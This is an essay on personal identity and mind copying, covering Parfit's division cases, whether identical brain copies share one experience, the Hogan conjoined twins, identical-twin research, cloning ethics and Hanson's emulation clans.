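Parfit thinks the question all these theories address matters less than we suppose. *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* continues the story of the replica on Mars with a new machine that leaves the traveller on Earth alive but damages his heart. He has a few days to live and talks on a screen to his replica, who promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. Parfit (1987) considers it fairly clear that the replica isn't the traveller and that the traveller is about to die. But he argues that dying while the replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival.

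Parfit's argument in *The Unimportance of Identity* starts with transplants in which the brain survives. He imagines that a spinal injury has left him partly paralysed while his identical twin is dying of a brain disease, and that surgeons could graft his head onto his twin's body. If the donor were a stranger, we might wonder whether the different hands, height and strength would make the patient a different person. His twin's body is just like his own, apart from the paralysis, so the only question left is whether it matters that his brain will control a different body. The example relies on the twins' bodies being alike and doesn't assume that the twins are the same person.

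If people are bodies, the man who wakes up is the brother, who wrongly thinks he is Parfit. Parfit rejects this view, but says he should have the operation even if it is true, because it would only give him a new body below the neck. If he were sure of surviving, he would think of it as a large transplant, no more alarming in itself than a new heart. He doesn't see why describing the result as someone else should make it a disaster.

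In the next case, surgeons transplant only half of his brain. People have survived losing half their brain to a stroke or injury, and Parfit supposes that either half of his could support his whole mental life. If one half is destroyed and the other goes into a body just like his, he survives. Parfit then asks what happens if each half goes into a different body. *Parfit on Division* retells this case with identical triplets in a car crash. Albert's body is ruined, and his brothers Berford and Clyde have severe brain damage. Surgeons put half of Albert's brain into each brother's head, and each patient wakes up certain that he is Albert.

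Identical siblings again make the case fair. If one of the new bodies looked like Albert and the other didn't, we could pick the one that did. As it is, the bodies match and each contains half of his brain. Parfit's argument runs as follows:

1. The original person can't be both patients, and nothing could make him one and not the other, so he is neither.
2. He is related to each patient exactly as he would be if the other half of his brain had been destroyed, and then he would have survived.
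3. So this relation contains everything that matters in survival, although it isn't identity.

Parfit compares this with a community in which every couple has twins and children suffer badly if they grow up alone. The parents believe that every child must have a twin. When triplets are born, none of them has a twin, but only because each has two siblings. It would be silly to grieve, since children need only one sibling to avoid growing up alone. Similarly, Parfit thinks what matters is that at least one future person will continue his mental life.

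This doesn't yet apply to emulations, because both patients have part of the original brain. Parfit (1993) acknowledges that someone could accept the argument and still think it matters greatly that the brain continues. In reply, he imagines that all his brain cells have a fatal defect and that surgeons can replace them with healthy duplicates. Using the same new cells, they could either replace a hundredth of the brain in each of a hundred operations, or remove all the old parts before inserting any new ones. On Weber's view, Parfit could survive the first method but not the second. Parfit accepts that one brain continues only in the first case, but can't believe that the order in which surgeons remove and insert cells is worth caring about.

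Mark Johnston, another philosopher, disagrees with Parfit. He argues that even if the order of the operations is trivial in itself, it matters if it determines whether you live. He adds that if a thing can matter only when the facts it consists of matter by themselves, nothing matters, since everything consists of particles. Parfit answers that he means a closer relationship than the one between things and their particles, because you could know where all the particles are without knowing about copses or people. But if you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, you learn nothing more about the hill when someone calls them a copse. Likewise, if you know everything about the brains and memories of Maria and her copy, you learn nothing more when someone calls the copy Maria.

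That answers the point about particles well, but Johnston can still insist that survival is what people care about in the first place. Parfit himself admits that he would not look forward to his replica's life as he looks forward to his own. He suspects that this special concern for one's own future has no real basis, and that it may weaken in people who accept his view.

### Five cases, eight answers

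All these theories agree that Clara and Maria are different people. Clara is a different animal with a different brain, and no chain of memories leads from Maria's life to hers. She isn't a stage in Maria's life, a branch of Maria's mind or a token of the same psychological type. The same is true of the clone. So the fact that identical twins are two people doesn't support any of the theories over the others. The theories disagree only about individuals who inherit Maria's mind, which neither a twin nor a clone does.

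The table lists answers to the question "Is this individual Maria?" All answers except those in the first two rows are based on the assumption that psychological continuity can have any reliable cause, including a scan.

| View | Twin | Newborn clone | One copy, Maria's brain destroyed | One copy, Maria still alive | Two copies, Maria's brain destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria is an animal | No | No | No | No, the survivor is | Neither |
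| Maria needs the same continuing brain | No | No | No | No, the survivor is | Neither |
| Psychological continuity, with no branching | No | No | Yes | No, and nor is the survivor | Neither |
| Closest continuer | No | No | Yes | No, the survivor is | Neither |
| Two people from the start | No | No | Yes | Copy and survivor are two people who shared Maria's past | The copies are two people who shared Maria's past |
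| Branching identity | No | No | Yes | Yes, and so is the survivor | Both |
| A person as a type | No | No | Same type, new token | Same type, but only the survivor is also the same token | Both are the same type, neither is the same token |
| Identity is not what matters | No | No | An empty question, but about as good as survival | No, but Maria has what matters in the copy too | Neither, but nothing important is lost |

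## Could two copies share one experience?

Suppose a clinic runs a scan of Maria's brain on two computers, with the same virtual room, the same inputs and the same list of random numbers. The two copies will go through exactly the same states. No pair of twins has ever done this, however similar their experiences. If the copies get a headache, there might be two headaches that feel the same, or one headache that both machines produce.

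Whether two copies share one experience is a separate question from whether they are one person. Someone who believes that both copies are Maria can still say that she has two headaches at once. It may also be possible for two people to share a single headache. As before, we assume that the copies are conscious.

### Duplication and unification

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) names the two answers. *Duplication*, which he defends, is the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, and *unification* is the view that they have only one.

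Bostrom's first argument is about pain. Suppose someone is considering copying a brain that is in agony. If duplication is true, the copy will be in agony too, which is a strong reason not to make it. If unification is true, the copy adds no pain. Unification would also mean that torturing someone does no harm if a brain in exactly the resulting state already exists elsewhere, which Bostrom finds very hard to believe.

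The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, which he thinks is quite likely. Every possible state of a human brain would then occur somewhere by chance. According to unification, nobody could cause or prevent any pain or pleasure, because every such experience would exist anyway.

An infinite universe is also a problem for duplication. It would already contain infinitely many copies of every pain, and adding one more doesn't make the total larger. But a supporter of duplication can at least say that this particular pain exists because somebody caused it.

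Bostrom's second argument is that, in an infinite universe, observations would be useless as evidence if experiences that match exactly counted only once. Astronomers find that the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will read 3.1 because of a fault or a hallucination. We can still trust our reading, because if the true figure is 2.7, far more observers will see 2.7 than 3.1. But there are presumably as many different ways of seeing a reading of 3.1 as of seeing 2.7. If matching experiences counted only once, the two readings would therefore be equally common whatever the true temperature was, and ours would not be evidence for either figure.

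He also appeals to intuition. If unification were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain is ever in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that already exists elsewhere.

One could object that the first two arguments base a factual claim about experience on what would be convenient for ethics and science. Bostrom suggests that these consequences may be part of what gives the question its meaning, since a physicalist could otherwise dismiss it as a dispute about words. This won't satisfy someone who thinks there is a plain fact about the number of headaches. The appeal to intuition avoids the objection. It is hard to believe that whether Maria's head hurts tonight could depend on a brain in another galaxy.

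### Swapping two brains a quarter at a time

Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, defends unification with a story about a mad scientist. Your brain lies at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other. Electrodes feed both brains the signals yours would get if it were still in your head, so you notice nothing.

The scientist instantly swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate. It seems natural to say that you are still at your end of the table. He swaps the other three quarters one at a time, and no single swap seems to move you. Yet all of your original brain is now at the other end. If he had exchanged the two brains whole, you would have said that you had moved, though the result would have been the same.

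Zuboff can't believe that this difference in history determines where you are. He concludes that a single subject was having a single experience at both ends of the table from the start. He compares an experience to a novel, much as Walker compares a person to *Hamlet*. Swapping the first halves of two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* doesn't change the novel or Huck.

Bostrom replies that the story doesn't count against duplication. At every moment there is a brain at each end of the table, and each has an experience. Whether we say that the brains have changed places or exchanged their matter, there are two experiences. This seems right. The swaps make it puzzling where *you* are, but not how many headaches there are. Someone who thinks that a brain survives slow but not sudden replacement can also accept that history matters.

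The comparison with a novel isn't convincing either. A headache happens at a particular time, so it is more like a performance than a text, and two performances of a play are two events even if every gesture matches. The blogger Edralis makes a similar point in *Experiences And Generators* about a person who has exactly the same dream every night. The dreams would feel identical but still be separate events. Zuboff has to say that the dreamer experiences the dream only once.

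Zuboff's second argument is based on luck. If you found a thousand coins on the floor, all showing heads, and one person told you the coins were fair while another said they had two heads, it would be more reasonable to believe the second. Likewise, your existence would be an astonishing coincidence if you could exist only as one particular parcel of matter arranged in one particular way, but no coincidence if any conscious being would have been you. However, you could have found a mixture of heads and tails, whereas nobody can observe that they failed to exist. Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence can be evidence in the way the coins are.

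Zuboff extends this argument far beyond copies. Suppose that one of the brains on the table feels a jab in the back while the other hears a pleasant voice. He holds that a single subject has both experiences, though neither brain has any sign of the other's. By the same reasoning, he concludes that all conscious beings are one person. Few people will accept that conclusion, but unification doesn't require it, since one could hold that exact copies share an experience only while they match.

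### A painful minute on two machines

Suppose both of Maria's copies burn a hand on a virtual stove and are in pain for a minute. The two machines match perfectly for the first 30 seconds. Then a bell rings in one copy's kitchen and not in the other's. Duplication counts two pains throughout:

2 × 60 = 120 seconds of pain

Unification counts one pain until the bell and two afterwards:

30 + (2 × 30) = 90 seconds of pain

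| When the inputs differ | Total pain under duplication | Total pain under unification |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 120 seconds | 60 seconds |
| After 30 seconds | 120 seconds | 90 seconds |
| From the start | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |

If unification is true, ringing the bell adds 30 seconds of pain to the world, even though the sound itself is painless. The clinic could prevent this by keeping the two kitchens the same. If duplication is true, the bell doesn't change the total amount of pain, and the clinic can reduce that total only by easing the pain or stopping a machine.

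The two runs don't have to happen at the same time. Zuboff thinks an experience is the same one whenever it occurs, so if the clinic ran the identical minute every day for a year, there would still be only 60 seconds of pain. If duplication is right, there would be just over six hours of it, all from a single machine.

The copies couldn't settle the matter. For the first 30 seconds both would say the same things whichever view was true, and neither would feel a pain divide in two when the bell rang. Unification also needs a rule for how large a difference must be before there are two experiences. If the bell was too quiet for the copy to hear, the two machines would be in different states, but the experiences might still match exactly. Zuboff counts experiences by their content, so he could say there was still only one. If the copy did hear it, her pain might still feel the same as the other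 copy's, and we would have to decide whether two different experiences can share a part.

### How one experience could become two

If duplication is true, there must be a point at which one experience becomes two. Bostrom looks for it by imagining a computer made of copper wire that runs an emulation and its virtual world. Engineers turn it into two computers:

1. At the start, current flows along each wire.
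2. The engineers imagine a flat surface that divides each wire lengthwise. No current happens to cross it.
3. They slide a thin insulating sheet into the wire along that surface.
4. They pull the two halves of every wire apart and end up with two separate computers.

Imagining a surface can't create an experience, and the last step only moves apart two halves that already work independently. So the doubling must happen when the sheet goes in. Strangely, the sheet doesn't stop any current, because none was crossing. It changes what *would* have happened in other circumstances. Before the sheet went in, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have gone round through the lower half. Afterwards, each half could have handled different inputs.

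If the engineers add the insulation gradually, Bostrom thinks the result depends on how they do it. If they insulate one component at a time, the computer at first has pairs of tiny parallel parts whose outputs rejoin immediately. A single part is too simple to have an experience, so no experience has doubled yet. As the separate stretches get longer, some become large enough to support a piece of experience on their own, and that piece then exists twice.

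This could matter for real machines, because some aircraft computers run the same calculation on three processors and take a majority vote in case one fails. Under Bostrom's rule, an emulation on such a system would seem to have one experience if the processors voted after every tiny operation, but there might be three experiences if the processors ran separately for several seconds between votes.

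### Fractions of an experience

The engineers could instead insulate the whole computer at once with a sheet that leaks at random. There is one computer if the sheet always leaks and two if it never does. To work out what happens in between, Bostrom considers a simpler case, a single computer with unreliable parts.

One common part is an AND gate, which should output 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each gate gives the right output only 99% of the time, purely by chance. The probability that 1,000 such operations in a row all go right is:

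0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

An emulation would need vastly more operations than that, but a perfect run is still possible. Suppose the machine does go through exactly the states that a reliable machine would. There would be an experience if its gates were perfectly reliable. Bostrom thinks there would be none if every output were completely random, because the machine would match the program only by accident. He finds it implausible that experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability between these extremes.

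He concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly as the gates get less reliable. The pain keeps all its parts and feels exactly the same, but there is less of it, perhaps 0.85 of a pain. Two partly separated computers might have 1.78 experiences between them, so the painful minute would contain about 107 seconds of pain.

It is hard to see how there could be less of a pain that feels just the same. Bostrom answers that there is less of it in the sense that one person having a headache involves less pain than two people having identical ones. One could say instead that there is no definite answer to how many experiences an unreliable machine has. Bostrom replies that fractions could then be a more precise way of talking about such cases.

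A critic could object that the same signals flow on a lucky run as on a reliable machine, so it shouldn't matter what else the gates might have done. This is a serious objection, but if only the actual signals matter, a heap of random switches that happened to flip in the right order for a minute would be in as much pain as Maria's copy.

Bostrom also uses fractional amounts of experience to challenge Chalmers's argument about Joe. As chips replaced Joe's neurons, the amount of his experience might fall to nothing while its quality stayed the same, so Joe wouldn't be wrong about its quality. Bostrom accepts that Chalmers's conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Bostrom's own reasons for expecting fractional amounts also don't apply to Joe, because Joe's chips work perfectly.

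### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

In one human case, two people may share an experience. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in October 2006, are twins joined at the head, and doctors believe they are identical. Brain images show what looks like a thin band of tissue between their brains. Their neurosurgeon calls it a thalamic bridge because he thinks it links one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus passes on signals from all the senses except smell and plays an important part in pain.

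*Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011), a *New York Times Magazine* article, is the main eyewitness report. Dominus spent five days with the family when Krista and Tatiana were four. As Krista gulped juice through a straw, Tatiana, who wasn't looking, put a hand below her breastbone and said "Whoa!" When Dominus tickled Tatiana's foot where Krista couldn't see it, Krista said, "Now do me." Each girl could sometimes name a toy that only her sister could see, or point to the place where someone was touching her sister.

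At other times they failed. Their neurologist gave Tatiana a stuffed turkey out of Krista's sight and asked Krista what it was. Krista guessed "Robin?", which the neurologist considered remarkably close. David Carmel, a neuroscientist, suggested that one twin might instead be feeling her sister's tiny movements and associating them with a familiar toy.

This explanation works less well for a test the neurosurgeon did when the girls were two. He covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light in Tatiana's eyes. The electrodes recorded a strong response from the back of Krista's head, where the brain processes vision. The same thing happened when he swapped the girls' roles. But he didn't publish the results, and scalp electrodes are poor at locating activity in the brain. Many neuroscientists who saw one of the brain images were reluctant to confirm exactly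 what the band connects.

Cochrane (2020), in *A case of shared consciousness*, adds observations from two Canadian television documentaries. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can report what both of Krista's eyes see, while Krista can report what one of Tatiana's sees. Each girl can move three, and possibly all four, of her own limbs and one of her sister's. They also say they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggests asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same moment. The chance of matching by luck would be about one in a thousand for a single try and one in a billion for three in a row.

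Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of the twins. *Shared consciousness and asymmetry*, a 2022 philosophy paper, notes that there had been none by then. The informal reports don't always agree. According to Dominus, Krista likes ketchup, and Tatiana tries to scrape the taste off her own tongue when Krista eats it. In Cochrane's account, Tatiana likes it and Krista tries to stop her.

Despite the link, the girls behave like two people. They have different tastes and tempers, they fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. One morning, while their mother was dressing them in different colours, Krista announced, "I am just me", and Tatiana said the same.

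### One pain or two matching pains?

Even if information crosses the bridge, the twins may not share any experiences. In one of Cochrane's examples, someone strokes Krista's cheek and both girls feel it. They could share a single sensation, as two listeners might share one note, D, while one hears it with an F sharp and the other with an F natural. Or they could have two matching sensations, either because the signal splits before either girl is conscious of it or because Krista's sensation causes a replica in Tatiana.

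The neurosurgeon's explanation of their vision is of this last kind. He thinks the signal from one girl's eyes divides at her thalamus, like current in a forked wire, and that each girl's visual cortex then processes it separately. If so, each girl would have her own experience of the same toy.

Cochrane thinks no practical test could tell whether two people share one sensation or have two matching ones. Two separate sensations could be exactly alike, and two people could share a sensation but pay different amounts of attention to it or disagree about whether it was pleasant. In principle, one could try to change the basic quality of the sensation for one twin without changing it for the other. If this were possible, there would be two sensations, but nobody can control a brain precisely enough to run the test.

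He argues that the twins probably do share some pains, meaning that both are conscious of the very same pain, although they may work out separately where it is and what to do about it. Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious, so he thinks each aspect of an experience occurs where the brain processes it. Much of the processing of pain happens in the thalamus or before it. If Krista hurts her arm, that processing takes place in her brain, and Tatiana can feel the pain only by drawing on it. A second copy of the result would be wasteful, so there probably isn't one.

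The weakest step in this argument is the one from where a brain processes pain to where the pain itself is. On many theories, activity in the thalamus becomes conscious only through interaction with other parts of the brain, which the twins don't share. Cochrane replies that such interaction may make a pain conscious without being where the pain is. But he accepts that if consciousness consists entirely in bringing information together across a whole brain, the twins can't share any experiences.

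Krista and Tatiana's behaviour is ambiguous. During one headache, Krista first said her sister had it, and then both girls howled at the same instant. Tatiana later said it belonged to both of them. But when Tatiana landed badly while sledging, Krista said she had felt it and it hadn't hurt, though she cried too.

Krista's remark about her sister's headache suggests another possibility. Philosophers have generally assumed that if you notice a pain by introspection, you can't be wrong about whose it is. In *Introspective Misidentification*, Langland-Hassan argues that the twins show how you could be. Tatiana might be directly aware of an experience that occurs in Krista's mind and mistake it for her own. The experience would then be Krista's alone, not shared. Langland-Hassan argues only that nothing we know rules this out, because too little is known about the twins' brains and how introspection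 works to say whether it really happens.

### Likeness without a link

If the Hogans do share experiences, the cause is almost certainly the band of tissue and not their genes. Other identical twins have equally similar genomes but can't taste each other's juice. The Hogans also don't need to be especially alike to share an experience. They disagree about food, and Krista is allergic to canned corn while Tatiana isn't. On Cochrane's account, two people can share a pain if both their brains use the same piece of processing, however different they are otherwise.

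Maria's two copies, by contrast, match perfectly but aren't connected. If Unification is right, they share one experience just because they match. If matching isn't enough, they have two experiences from the start, and they remain as separate as any other two people when their lives begin to differ.

Engineers could build a link between two emulations. Cochrane thinks it feasible that two ordinary people with connected brains could learn to share experiences after a period of adjustment, though the Hogans' brains have adapted to their connection since before birth. But when one computer sends data to another, the second usually makes its own copy. A signal sent from one emulation's thalamus to the other's might therefore only cause a second, matching pain. To give the emulations the best chance of sharing a single pain, the engineers would have to run one simulated thalamus that served both.

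They would at least know whether they had done so. They could also try a test that is impossible with the Hogans, by changing the simulated activity behind one copy's pain and checking whether the other's had to change too. That would show whether the two copies depended on the same process, but not whether the pain was in the part they shared.

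## How would copies feel about each other?

Even with no link between their minds, Maria and her copy could meet, talk and quarrel. Identical twins are the best evidence we have for how the two might get along. They have spent their lives beside someone very like themselves, and researchers can interview them and watch how they treat each other. Most are close and have no doubt about who they are, but no twin has had to deal with someone else who remembers living her life.

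### What twins say about being alike

Prainsack and Spector (2006), in *Twins*, interviewed identical twins from a London register about what it is like to share all their genes with someone, and interviewed fraternal twins and people without a twin for comparison. According to Discover's humorous column *Blinded by Science*, there were 17 identical pairs, and most of them said they felt like individuals and thought of being a twin as a "blessing". They attached no great importance to their genes when they explained what being a twin meant to them.

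All three groups found it strange to imagine having been born into another group. So the twins may be content partly because people tend to prefer the life they know. A clone who had always known she was a clone might feel the same way. Maria's copy would not have this advantage, because she would remember 40 years of being the only Maria.

Prainsack and Spector also asked how the twins would feel if someone had made them genetically identical on purpose, or if their double had been born a few years earlier or later. Some people objected that cloning interferes with nature or God's will, but only when talking in general terms. The more easily they could relate an example to their own lives, the less often they said this. They disliked the possible motives of whoever did the cloning. Prainsack and Spector conclude that a clone might value her closeness to the donor, but might suffer from other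 people's belief that someone who looks like somebody else is less of an individual. Twins already meet this attitude. In Sapiens, an identical twin describes how people constantly called her and her sister "the Davis twins" instead of using their names.

The psychologist Nancy Segal argues in *Psychological Features of Human Reproductive Cloning* (Psychiatric Times) that being so alike does twins little harm. If it damaged their sense of who they are, identical twins would be unusually common among psychiatric patients, and they aren't. A Danish study found a lower suicide rate among twins than among other people. Identical twins are more likely than fraternal twins to call each other their best friend. Segal also cites the thousands of twins who attend twin festivals every year, but this is her weakest evidence, because twins who dislike being twins presumably stay at home.

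This closeness could come from being alike or from growing up together, and the difference matters for Maria's copy. Maria and Clara have had 40 years to learn how to get on. Maria and her copy would be far more alike, but would never have spent time together. Segal reports that twins who had grown up apart felt closer to each other after they met than to the adoptive siblings they had grown up with. This suggests that people don't need a shared childhood to feel close. But it was also true of fraternal twins, so it doesn't depend on identical genes. Someone who has just found a lost twin also has other reasons for strong feelings.

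The death of a twin shows how much a shared life can matter. The British Psychological Society describes interviews in which a 90-year-old identical twin called Norah told researchers, "I'm only half now." If Maria died, her copy might be badly shaken, but the copy would not have lost a longtime companion.

### Telling your own face from your twin's

People usually recognise their own face faster than a friend's. In *Is That Me or My Twin?*, Martini, Bufalari and colleagues (2015) looked for this advantage in ten pairs of identical twins aged 18 to 23. For each pair, they also tested a close friend or relative of the same sex who saw the twins almost every day. They photographed all three people, cropped the pictures to the face and converted them to greyscale. Each participant completed 336 trials. In each trial, a face appeared on a screen for 30 milliseconds, either upright or upside down,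 and the participant pressed one of three keys to say whose it was.

The researchers combined speed and accuracy into one score:

score = proportion of correct answers / response time

The twins scored 0.052 for their own face and 0.051 for their twin's, so they had no advantage with their own. They did better with their friend's face, at 0.070. The friends scored 0.065 for their own face and only 0.037 for each twin's.

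The friends seem to show the usual advantage for their own faces, but their test was easier because nobody else in their set of pictures looked like them. The score for a face without a double was 0.065 or 0.070, whether or not it was the viewer's own. It is fairer to compare a twin's own face with the other twin's, and the twins showed no advantage there. They had still learned from a lifetime of looking at each other, and were better than their friends at telling the two matching faces apart when the pictures were upright, with an average score of 0.061 against 0.041.

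Twins who thought they looked most alike were the worst at recognising themselves. Twins who worried a lot about their relationships or gave relationships little importance also did badly, but a finding about personality from 20 people needs repeating. The confusion is very brief. In a pilot test, six other people got at least 90% of the upright faces right after seeing them for 60 milliseconds. Reed, in *Human Cloning*, writes of herself and her identical sister that "there's no confusion about who is who", and the experiment gives no reason to doubt her.

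Martini and colleagues suggest that twins rely less than other people on a stored picture of their own face to recognize themselves, and more on cues such as whether the face in the mirror moves when they do. Maria might therefore be better prepared than someone without a twin to meet a copy with her face, since she has seen a face like hers on Clara all her life.

### Would they cooperate?

Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, tested how well twins look after each other's interests. They had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play the *prisoner's dilemma*. In a typical version, two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, they get 3 points each, and if neither does, they get 1 each. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the other gets 5. A player gets more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so two selfish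 players end up with less than two cooperative ones.

Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins, and kept it up more consistently. Segal and Hershberger had predicted this from evolutionary theory, according to which helping a relative can spread one's own genes. Suppose that a player values each of her partner's points at *w* times one of her own. If her partner cooperates, she should too as long as:

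3 + 3*w* > 5, which means *w* > 2/3

If her partner doesn't cooperate, she should still do so as long as:

5*w* > 1 + *w*, which means *w* > 1/4

If *w* were just the share of genes the two have in common, it would be 1 for identical twins, who should always cooperate, and 1/2 for fraternal twins, who should cooperate only with a partner who doesn't. Nobody would expect real brothers and sisters to behave like that, so shared genes can't be all that matters. A blog post called *How identical twin sisters feel about nieces vs their own daughters* makes a similar point. An identical twin is as closely related to her sister's daughter as to her own, but the writer has heard that such women usually care more about their own children, which is plausible but only hearsay.

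Maria's copy has no genes to pass on, so the evolutionary argument gives Maria little reason to favour her. But copies might have another reason to cooperate, which is that they think alike. Suppose that a player treats her own choice as a sign of what the other will do, and thinks there is a probability *q* that they will choose the same. She can then expect 3*q* points if she cooperates and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) if she doesn't. Cooperating is better if:

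3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, which means *q* > 5/7, or about 71%

For two copies with exactly the same state and inputs, *q* is 100%. They can only get 3 points each or 1 point each, so even a copy who cared nothing for the other might decide to cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. The reason also gets weaker as the copies' lives diverge. Maria and her copy would probably still think much alike after a day, but they would not be facing the same choice if one had the house and the other wanted it.

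### A clone's life in the shadow

A clone would have a problem that twins don't, because somebody with her genes would already have lived much of a life. The bioethicist Søren Holm gave this worry its usual name in *A Life in the Shadow* (1998). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people might constantly compare the clone with the donor and expect her to match the donor's successes. She might come to feel that her life had already been lived. The problem could be worst for a child cloned from a dead sibling, because the parents might be more devoted to the child they had lost.

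The US President's Council on Bioethics made a similar argument in 2002, in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes. Identical twins start life together, before either has shown what she can do, whereas a clone would grow up knowing how the donor's talents had turned out, when the donor had gone bald and perhaps what the donor had died of. The council accepted that genes don't fix a person's future, but worried that the clone might feel as if they did.

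Defenders of cloning reply that twins see themselves as distinct people and that an age gap should make this easier. Dan Brock, another bioethicist, adds that a clone who wrongly believes her future is closed still has an open one. That is true but doesn't answer the council, which was worried about the belief itself. He argues more convincingly that a clone who knew her donor had developed heart disease at 50 could change her diet at 20, though this would be no comfort if the disease were untreatable, like Huntington's. The writer Julian Sanchez notes in *Breaking News* (2006) that one might doubt whether twins tell us much about being one of 30 clones of somebody who has already lived his life.

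Bryan Caplan, who doubts that emulations would be conscious, is enthusiastic about clones. In a 2010 Econlib post, he asked readers whether his next book should include a confession that he hoped to clone himself and raise the baby as his son. He was sure that they would have a "sublime bond" and that the boy would be delighted, because "I would love to be raised by me". Caplan already had identical twin sons, and thought that arguments against cloning insulted them.

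The New Atlantis replied that no thoughtful person had claimed that having a genetic double makes someone worth less, and that a boy born decades later might not enjoy what Caplan thinks he himself would have enjoyed. One of Caplan's readers, Badger, said he would hate to have himself as a father because he would feel a stronger need to rebel than with a father unlike him. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted that Caplan would think differently about similarity once his children rebelled. Caplan answered on Econlib that he saw no reason to, because he thinks upbringing has little lasting effect. Another reader, Philo, pointed out that if Caplan was born rebellious, he should expect his clone to be rebellious too.

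Caplan's confidence seems hard to justify. Even identical twins are only moderately alike in personality, and a clone would also grow up in a different decade. Caplan admits that he would be happier with a child who had a lot in common with him, and that hope could burden a boy who turned out differently.

A reader called AMW imagined Caplan telling his teenage clone that he remembered what it was like "to be *you* in school". This wouldn't be literally true of a clone, since Caplan was a different boy at a different school in a different century. But Maria could truthfully say it to her copy, because they would both remember the same school years. If the clinic stored the scan for ten years before running it, the copy would wake at 40 and meet a Maria of 50, who could tell her how the novel had sold and which of her teeth would need to come out. The copy could still make other choices, but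 she would find a warning from Maria harder to ignore than one from a parent.

### Hanson's clans

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016) imagines a future in which all the emulations of one original person form a *clan*, some with perhaps billions of members. A new copy can get a good idea of her own future by watching older members of her clan do the same job. Hanson calls fellow clan members "super-twins", whom an emulation could talk to or ask for help at any time, in a passage Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions* (Bet On It).

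Hanson predicts that emulations will trust their clans more than we trust our families or identical twins. Clans would therefore borrow money, negotiate over work and accept legal liability as units. Emulations could also do things that twins can't, such as using a secret to persuade someone without revealing it. Suppose Maria's copy knows a secret that would persuade another emulation to agree with her. Each of them makes a temporary copy, which Hanson calls a *spur*, and puts it into a sealed program. The first spur tells the second the secret, and the program releases only the second spur's yes or no. The other emulation can rely on that answer because it comes from a copy of herself.

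The evidence that copies would get on is limited. The twin experiment gives some support to the idea that people cooperate more with someone very like them. But it compared identical twins with fraternal twins, and both kinds had grown up together, so it doesn't show how much a person would trust a double she met for the first time at 40. Copies would also know each other's worst thoughts up to the day of the scan, which might make them more forgiving or more suspicious, depending on the thoughts.

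Hanson thinks copies wouldn't get along automatically, so clans would try to keep their members from arguing or competing with each other. He also thinks emulations would avoid complications by having only one member of a clan at any social gathering. Copies who split after making a plan would probably feel like the same person, while copies who openly disagreed would see themselves as different people. So members of a clan might trust each other only as long as they wanted compatible things.

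The hardest case for Hanson is the spur, a temporary copy that ends after a short task. He expects most emulations to be spurs, and thinks they would regard ending as a part of their lives that they had chosen not to remember. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* objects that each spur would be fully aware and have its own identity, so ending them could cause serious conflict. If Maria's copy made a spur at nine o'clock to check a translation, the spur would remember deciding to make one, but at ten she would have to accept that she was the one who would end.

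Hanson's best answer is selection. In the future he describes, about a thousand clans earn most of the wages. Someone who hated being a spur, or quarrelled with her own copies, would be a poor choice for copying and have few successors. Over time, most emulations would come from people who were unusually good at living and working with their own copies. This is plausible, but the prediction then applies to the winners of a harsh competition, and the first people to be copied might be nothing like them.

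In Overcoming Bias' *Cooperate or Specialize*, Hanson argues that copies would have even stronger reasons than relatives to favour one another, and that this could damage firms, cities and nations as family favouritism does now. He therefore expects future societies to be wary of clans.

### Watching your own marriage a hundred times

The Overcoming Bias post *Help Me Imagine* gives another example of what copies could learn from each other. Hanson asks readers to imagine a close community of fifty to a few hundred people who work together and mostly marry each other. Five years ago, with everyone's permission, somebody made a hundred exact copies of the community and spread them around the world. Members can find out how many of their copies are still with their spouse's copies, and what those couples have been fighting about.

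Some people would refuse to look at what happened in the other groups. Others might even eat the same dinners and see the same films as those groups, so that the groups' experiences would be a better guide to their own lives. Hanson points out that the news itself could cause trouble. For example, your wife may not mind that you stayed late at a party until she hears that most of her copies were furious.

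The worry about clones applies much more strongly to copies. A clone learns how one person with her genes fared in different circumstances. If 70 of your copies' 100 or so marriages had broken down over the same complaint, you would have good reason to fear for your own. But you would also have a chance to deal with the complaint early, and 30 or so examples of couples who had managed it.

### Two people who remember one wedding

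In Hanson's story, every copy of you has her own copy of your husband. Suppose instead that Maria is married to Paul, and that she is copied but he is not. Clara was a guest at the wedding, but Maria and her copy both remember saying the vows, and both love Paul. Twins can be jealous of each other's husbands, but each knows whose husband he is. Maria and her copy would each feel that Paul was already her husband.

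The same goes for the house, the savings and the job. The dying traveller in Parfit's story could take some comfort in his replica's promise to look after his family, but the promise would make little sense if he were going home to them himself.

Some of these claims would be easier to settle than others. Maria and her copy could split the savings, and the copy might need her half to pay for computer time. Both could have the file of the unfinished translation, though the publisher would want only one to finish it. The copy may have little use for a kitchen, but she may still mind losing the garden she planted. Their daughter could talk to both, and might like to. Paul could choose between them, and there is no reason to think he would choose the copy.

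If the scan had destroyed Maria's brain and the clinic had run two copies, neither copy would have her body, and they would have equal claims to what was hers, such as her house. The nearest ordinary case is two sisters who inherit a house from their mother, except that the sisters know the house was their mother's, while each copy would remember buying Maria's house herself.

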